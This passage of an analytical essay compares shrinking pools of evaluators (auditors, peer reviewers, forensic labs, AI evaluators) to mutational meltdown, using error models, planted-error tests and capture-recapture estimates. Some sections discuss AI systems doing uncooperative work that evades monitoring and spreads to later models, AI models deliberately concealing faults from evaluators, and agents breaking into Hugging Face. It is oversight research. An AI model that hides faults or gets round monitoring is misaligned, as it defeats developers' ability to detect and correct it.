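| Frontier AI evaluators | Yes | Partly | Probably | No sign | No | Unclear |

Only the yeast clearly meets condition 4, and the experimenters arranged that by how they transferred the cultures. For evaluators, only conditions 3 and 4 are in dispute.

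### Do smaller pools miss more errors?

Software inspections give fairly direct evidence. In the 1990s, professionals at NASA searched specifications whose defects the researchers already knew. Padberg's *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection* gives the results for six people who read a cash machine specification with 30 defects. Individually they found between 6 and 13 defects, and together they found 23.

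Having several inspectors helped less than it might have. If all the defects had been equally easy to find and the six inspectors had searched independently, they would probably have missed about four. In another inspection, a group of at least six found only 6 of 18 defects.

The table's results for audit firms and AI judges are weaker because they measure a pool by its number of evaluators. The number of large audit firms stayed at four, and a judge that is similar to the others adds little. A smaller pool misses more errors when the evaluators who leave were finding ones that nobody else found.

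### Do errors shrink the pool?

Unlike a harmful mutation, an evaluator's error can reduce the number of evaluators only if somebody notices it or its effects and reacts, for example if a donor withdraws money or an exhausted reviewer resigns. People who find the error can correct it, and they may decide that they need more evaluators.

Houston's crime laboratory is an extreme example. News reports in the 2000s called it the worst in the country. According to the Texas Observer (2022), it had a leaky roof and underqualified staff who lied about their credentials, and it caused wrongful convictions. An independent body, the Houston Forensic Science Center, took over from the police laboratory, so the city still had forensic science after the scandal. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) presents the new center as a model.

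Scots Wikipedia gained volunteers after its scandal, and AI evaluators gained influence after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Even the collapse of Arthur Andersen reduced the country's auditing capacity only slightly. But all these cases became well known because of a public failure, so they are a biased sample. A pool that shrank because its members came to find the work pointless would attract much less attention.

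Errors could also shrink a pool less directly, through overwork or budget cuts, but nobody appears to have documented either among AI evaluators.

The condition is easiest to meet when the evaluators are AI models, because a fault that current evaluators miss may appear in later ones. A model of this possibility by EleutherAI, an AI research group, divides the AI labour that builds new AI systems into cooperative and uncooperative work. Uncooperative work is work that developers would reject if they understood it, and that tends to produce more uncooperative work in later systems. People and cooperative AI improve the monitoring, while uncooperative AI finds ways around it. An undetected fault therefore shrinks the pool of working evaluators, even if the number of AI models stays the same.

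In the central estimate, uncooperative work starts at 5 percent of AI labour and settles at about 25 percent. It takes over completely if cooperative systems accidentally produce uncooperative ones more often than the group assumes, or if uncooperative systems are better at reproducing their own traits. But if only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself, the final uncooperative share is about 1.5 percent. The group says its evidence for the most important quantities is weak, and that most misbehaviour today does not reproduce itself. The model shows how condition 4 could hold for AI evaluators, but the group assumed the crucial step rather than measuring it.

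### When a pool settles and when it collapses

A much simpler model shows how strong the effect of errors on the pool has to be. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Ten new errors arrive in each period. Each of *N* evaluators works independently and has a 0.1 chance of catching any given error, whether the error is new or left over from earlier. An error escapes all of them with probability 0.9^*N*, and the number of undetected errors settles at:

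undetected errors = 10 × 0.9^*N* / (1 − 0.9^*N*)

That gives about 5 errors for ten evaluators, 27 for three and 90 for one. The number stops rising because evaluators catch more errors when there are more to catch. A lone evaluator who faces 100 errors catches ten, as many as arrive in the next period. Losing evaluators therefore raises the plateau but doesn't cause a collapse.

A shared blind spot removes the plateau. If one of the ten new errors in each period is of a kind that no evaluator can detect, those errors accumulate for as long as the process runs:

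| Evaluators | Undetected errors, no blind spot | With a blind spot, after 100 periods | With a blind spot, after 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 105 | 1,005 |
| 3 | 27 | 124 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 90 | 181 | 1,081 |

The size of the pool makes almost no difference in the long run. But the errors grow steadily, with one extra error per period, and growth has to accelerate to count as a meltdown.

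The pool can collapse only if errors drive evaluators out. In an example that ignores the blind spot, a pool of ten evaluators loses one for every four undetected errors and regains them if the number of errors falls. (Part-time staff count as fractions.) The pool settles at about eight evaluators and seven undetected errors. If one leaves for every two errors instead, the pool never settles, and the last evaluator has gone after nine periods. The pool collapses only if it loses one evaluator for fewer than about 2.8 errors, so a feedback loop alone is not enough to cause a collapse.

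Even the pool that loses one evaluator per four errors can withstand only ordinary bad luck. If its undetected errors ever exceed about 29, too few evaluators remain to bring the number down, and the pool collapses. A single period with more than about 60 new errors would be enough to cause this. If errors instead attract evaluators at the same rate, as they did for a while at Scots Wikipedia, the pool settles at about 11 evaluators and between four and five errors.

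Combining the blind spot with departures gives the closest match to a mutational meltdown. With one undetectable error per period and one departure for every four undetected errors, the pool takes about ten periods to lose half its members and only six more to lose the rest. A slower rate of departure would delay this but not prevent it, since the undetectable errors keep accumulating. This result assumes that errors nobody can detect still do enough damage to make people leave, which is the least certain step.

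The results of EleutherAI's more detailed model also depend heavily on what evaluators can see. Even if developers corrected known misbehaviour extremely fast, the uncooperative share would fall only to about 8 percent, because they can't correct what they haven't observed. The group counts any share above 10 percent as high risk. Getting below 10 percent would take about three times the monitoring in its central estimate, or correction about six times as fast.

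### A loop in which nobody leaves

Evaluators can also do less checking without any of them resigning. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long someone should spend checking a draft that may contain an error:

checking time = κ × ln(*q* / *q*†), where *q*† = κ / (*c* − *R*)

*q* is the share of drafts that contain an error, κ is the average time it takes to find one, *c* is the loss from missing it and *R* is the time it takes to repair it. κ, *c* and *R* are in minutes. If κ is 5, *c* is 600 and *R* is 10, the threshold *q*† is about 0.85 percent. Checking takes more time than it saves when *q* is below *q*†. When *q* is above *q*†, a reviewer who knows *q* lets an error through in about 0.85 percent of drafts, however high *q* is.

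A reviewer who trusts the drafts too much does worse. If 10 percent of drafts contain an error, the right checking time is about 12 minutes. A reviewer who believes the figure is 1 percent will check for less than a minute and let an error through in 8.5 percent of drafts.

Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that compared nine figures in a business brief with company filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. The experiment used one model with explicit instructions about costs, so human reviewers might respond less strongly.

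Lijo supplied the false belief, but reviewers could acquire one from their own results. If the costs are the same and 3 percent of drafts contain an error, a reviewer who starts with the correct belief finds errors in 2.2 percent of the first batch and misses the rest. If the reviewer then takes 2.2 percent as the true rate and checks less, the share found falls to 1.8 percent in the next batch and 1.6 percent in the one after. By the eighth batch the reviewer has stopped checking, although the drafts still contain errors at the same rate.

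This extension of Lijo's formula meets condition 4 if "pool" refers to the work evaluators do rather than the number of evaluators. The loop runs away only when errors are fairly rare, here below about 3.4 percent. At an error rate of 10 percent, the reviewer's estimate would settle at about 9 percent and do little harm. A reviewer could also escape the loop by allowing for missed errors, but would first need to know how many errors a check usually misses.

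### How evaluators differ from genes

Evaluators can look for their own mistakes, which no population of animals can do. The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners investigated after examiners in its field did unusually badly on one proficiency test. According to *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, its committee ruled out mixed-up samples and concluded that the examiners had made real errors. Some had let irrelevant information influence them. Others had misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusive results and guessed, or had treated a lack of differences as proof of a match. The committee recommended changes to the test and training.

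Evaluators can also borrow a better method from another field or reverse a bad decision, whereas a population has to wait for a helpful mutation or a migrant. But evaluators first have to know that something is wrong. The firearms examiners had a test with known answers, and without it there would have been no reason to investigate. Even known mistakes can last for years, as those in the original ImageNet labels have.

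Deliberate concealment by an AI model or a company makes the evaluators' position worse than the biological one, because random mutations don't hide. The analogy can account for some concealment. In the small model, concealment that halves each evaluator's chance of catching an error raises the plateau for ten evaluators from 5 to 15, about the same as losing half of them. The analogy fits less well if concealment improves every time the evaluators do, because the outcome then depends on which side adapts faster. But concealment takes time to develop, and in EleutherAI's model, monitoring usually detects a sudden rise in uncooperative behaviour before the AI systems have built the means to hide it.

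The evaluators' skill matters as well as their number. One expert who catches 65 percent of errors per period catches as many as ten of the model's evaluators together, so a small expert pool can catch more than a large inexperienced one. Genetic drift has no equivalent, because it depends on the number of animals and not on their ability. Yet experts may all find the same errors difficult. Briand, El Emam and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, used some of the same NASA inspections and found that differences between defects mattered more than differences between inspectors. Those inspectors were all professionals, so novices could still have done much worse. A small expert pool also loses far more of its ability to catch errors when one member leaves than a large pool does.

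Finally, people can rebuild failed oversight, as Houston did, while extinction is permanent. But rebuilding doesn't undo the harm, and Houston's new laboratory came too late for the people the old one had helped to convict. Across forensic science, Albright and colleagues point out, much of the evidence of wrongful convictions came from DNA testing, a new method that didn't depend on the older ones. Evaluators who fail without an independent check might not find out that they need to rebuild.

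### Bringing in outsiders

The small model suggests why adding an outsider could help more than adding another evaluator of the same kind. When the pool has the blind spot but no one departs, ten evaluators leave about five ordinary errors undetected, while errors in the blind spot grow without limit. An eleventh evaluator of the same kind reduces the undetected ordinary errors to about four. An outsider who catches a tenth of the blind-spot errors in each period holds those errors at nine.

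Medical journals have tried something similar in randomised trials. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, an analysis of 22 such trials, found that adding a statistician as an extra reviewer improved the final papers, but training the usual reviewers did not improve their reports. A Cochrane review of ten studies concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

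A statistician is useful because medical reviewers often lack statistical knowledge. An outsider who shares the pool's training and assumptions adds little. Outsiders can also bring errors, just as migrants in a genetic rescue can carry harmful variants. A pool that ignores outsiders, as Scots Wikipedia did for years, gains nothing from them.

### Planting errors

Planting known errors in the work that reviewers check makes it possible to estimate how many real errors they miss. If they find eight of ten planted errors and 40 real ones, they have presumably found about 80 percent of the real errors, so there are about 50 in all. Briand and colleagues trace this method in software to Harlan Mills. It assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find, but they cite a warning that planted ones are much easier to find. If the reviewers in this example caught only 40 percent of the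 real errors, there are 100 in all, and 60 remain rather than 10.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), 607 reviewers at the medical journal *BMJ* read papers into which the researchers had inserted nine major errors each. The reviewers found an average of about 2.6 on the first paper, and training made little difference. Three such reviewers would together catch about 64 percent of the errors if they missed them independently, and fewer if they tended to miss the same ones.

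The Houston laboratory's quality staff hide tests among analysts' real casework by inventing cases, with false names and police paperwork, and submitting them with the real evidence. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts completed 901 such cases between 2015 and 2018, all satisfactorily. The true failure rate on cases of this kind could still be as high as about 0.3 percent.

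Real cases may well be harder. For example, each invented DNA case used material from only one person. The definition of "satisfactory" was also broad enough to include cases that exposed faults. One of these planted cases was more useful than a perfect score would have been. A supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box for fingerprint work, so the laboratory added a third check.

Reviewers may behave differently when they recognise a test. Houston's analysts spotted 51 of the planted cases, some because the handwriting was too neat and one because a gun "smelled familiar". The laboratory gave a gift card for each correct guess and used the explanations to make later cases more convincing. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) describes an analysis in which firearms examiners who recognised a test were 43.5 percent more likely to answer "inconclusive", which many studies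 don't count as an error. The numbers were small, other researchers dispute the analysis, and the journal is investigating. But Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on hidden tests than on announced ones.

AI evaluators could use the same approach by giving colleagues a faulty grading script, or a model with a known hidden behaviour, as part of their ordinary work. They would then learn what share of such faults they catch, which Lijo's overtrusting reviewer doesn't know. But this takes staff time. Houston aims for planted cases to make up 5 percent of each section's workload, and its experience suggests that a programme needs at least two full-time staff. Also, nobody can plant a kind of error they haven't thought of, so people from outside the pool should choose the errors.

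### Looking twice

In the small model, an error missed in one period has the same chance of being caught in the next. That is optimistic, because whatever made the error hard to see the first time usually remains. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) tested whether AI reviewers catch more planted defects in computer code when they look again. On the second look, the reviewers kept every defect they had found on the first, but the gains all came from one of eight cases and weren't statistically significant. Chance variation was also large, as two groups of first reviews with the same design found the defect in 15 of 24 and 20 of 24 attempts.

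A second person's check is more useful if that person doesn't know the first answer. In ordinary firearms work at the Houston laboratory, the second examiner can see the first one's notes and conclusions. When the laboratory hid them, the two examiners initially reached different conclusions in 8 of 40 cases. They settled all eight by discussion, though not necessarily correctly. An examiner who had seen the first answer might never have questioned it.

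Evaluators can also re-examine old AI models with newer tests. EleutherAI finds in Anthropic's published reports that newer tests detect more misbehaviour in the same model, so the earlier tests must have missed some. If successive tests eventually stopped finding more, the last result would be a reasonable estimate of the model's misbehaviour. The group therefore recommends keeping old models, old tests and records of how people used the models. A good current record is weaker evidence, because in the group's simulations every path that ended well had a counterpart that ended badly with almost the same amount of observed misbehaviour.

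### Estimating what nobody found

Comparing two separate inspections can also help estimate how many errors both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch are marked.

If one reviewer finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with 10 in common, the second reviewer has found half of the first one's flaws. Assuming that the second reviewer also found half of all the flaws, there must be 30:

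estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two have found 25 different flaws between them, so about five remain unseen.

The estimate is too low if the reviewers have similar blind spots. If there are another 20 flaws that neither can detect, the overlap stays the same and the estimate is still 30, although the true total is 50. The estimate is also too low if some flaws are harder to find than others. If each reviewer has an 80 percent chance of finding each of 20 easy flaws and a 10 percent chance of finding each of 40 hard ones, each finds about 20 flaws, with about 13 in common. The formula gives a total of about 30, half the true number. Reviewers who specialise in different kinds of flaw have less overlap, which makes the estimate too high.

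Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on the NASA inspections, where the number of defects was known. The estimates were usually too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no version was accurate enough to rely on. With four or five inspectors, versions that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others were typically off by 5 to 16 percent. Few AI models seem to receive that many separate outside evaluations of the same kind.

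Other methods try to correct the bias. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (2006) drops the assumption that inspectors work independently. Padberg's method uses records of past inspections and gives a range instead of a single number. On half of the NASA inspections, its best single estimate was off by an average of 6.6 percent. On the other half, the method flagged its estimates as unreliable.

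*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) uses a more cautious estimate, which tends to be too high. The estimate is the number of defects that users have met exactly once, divided by the total number of encounters. If users report 1,000 encounters and six defects appear only once, at most about 0.6 percent of future encounters should involve a defect that nobody has found yet. In simulations, the average estimate never fell below the true figure. But users can only report defects they recognise, so this estimate would also miss a fault that everyone mistakes for normal behaviour.
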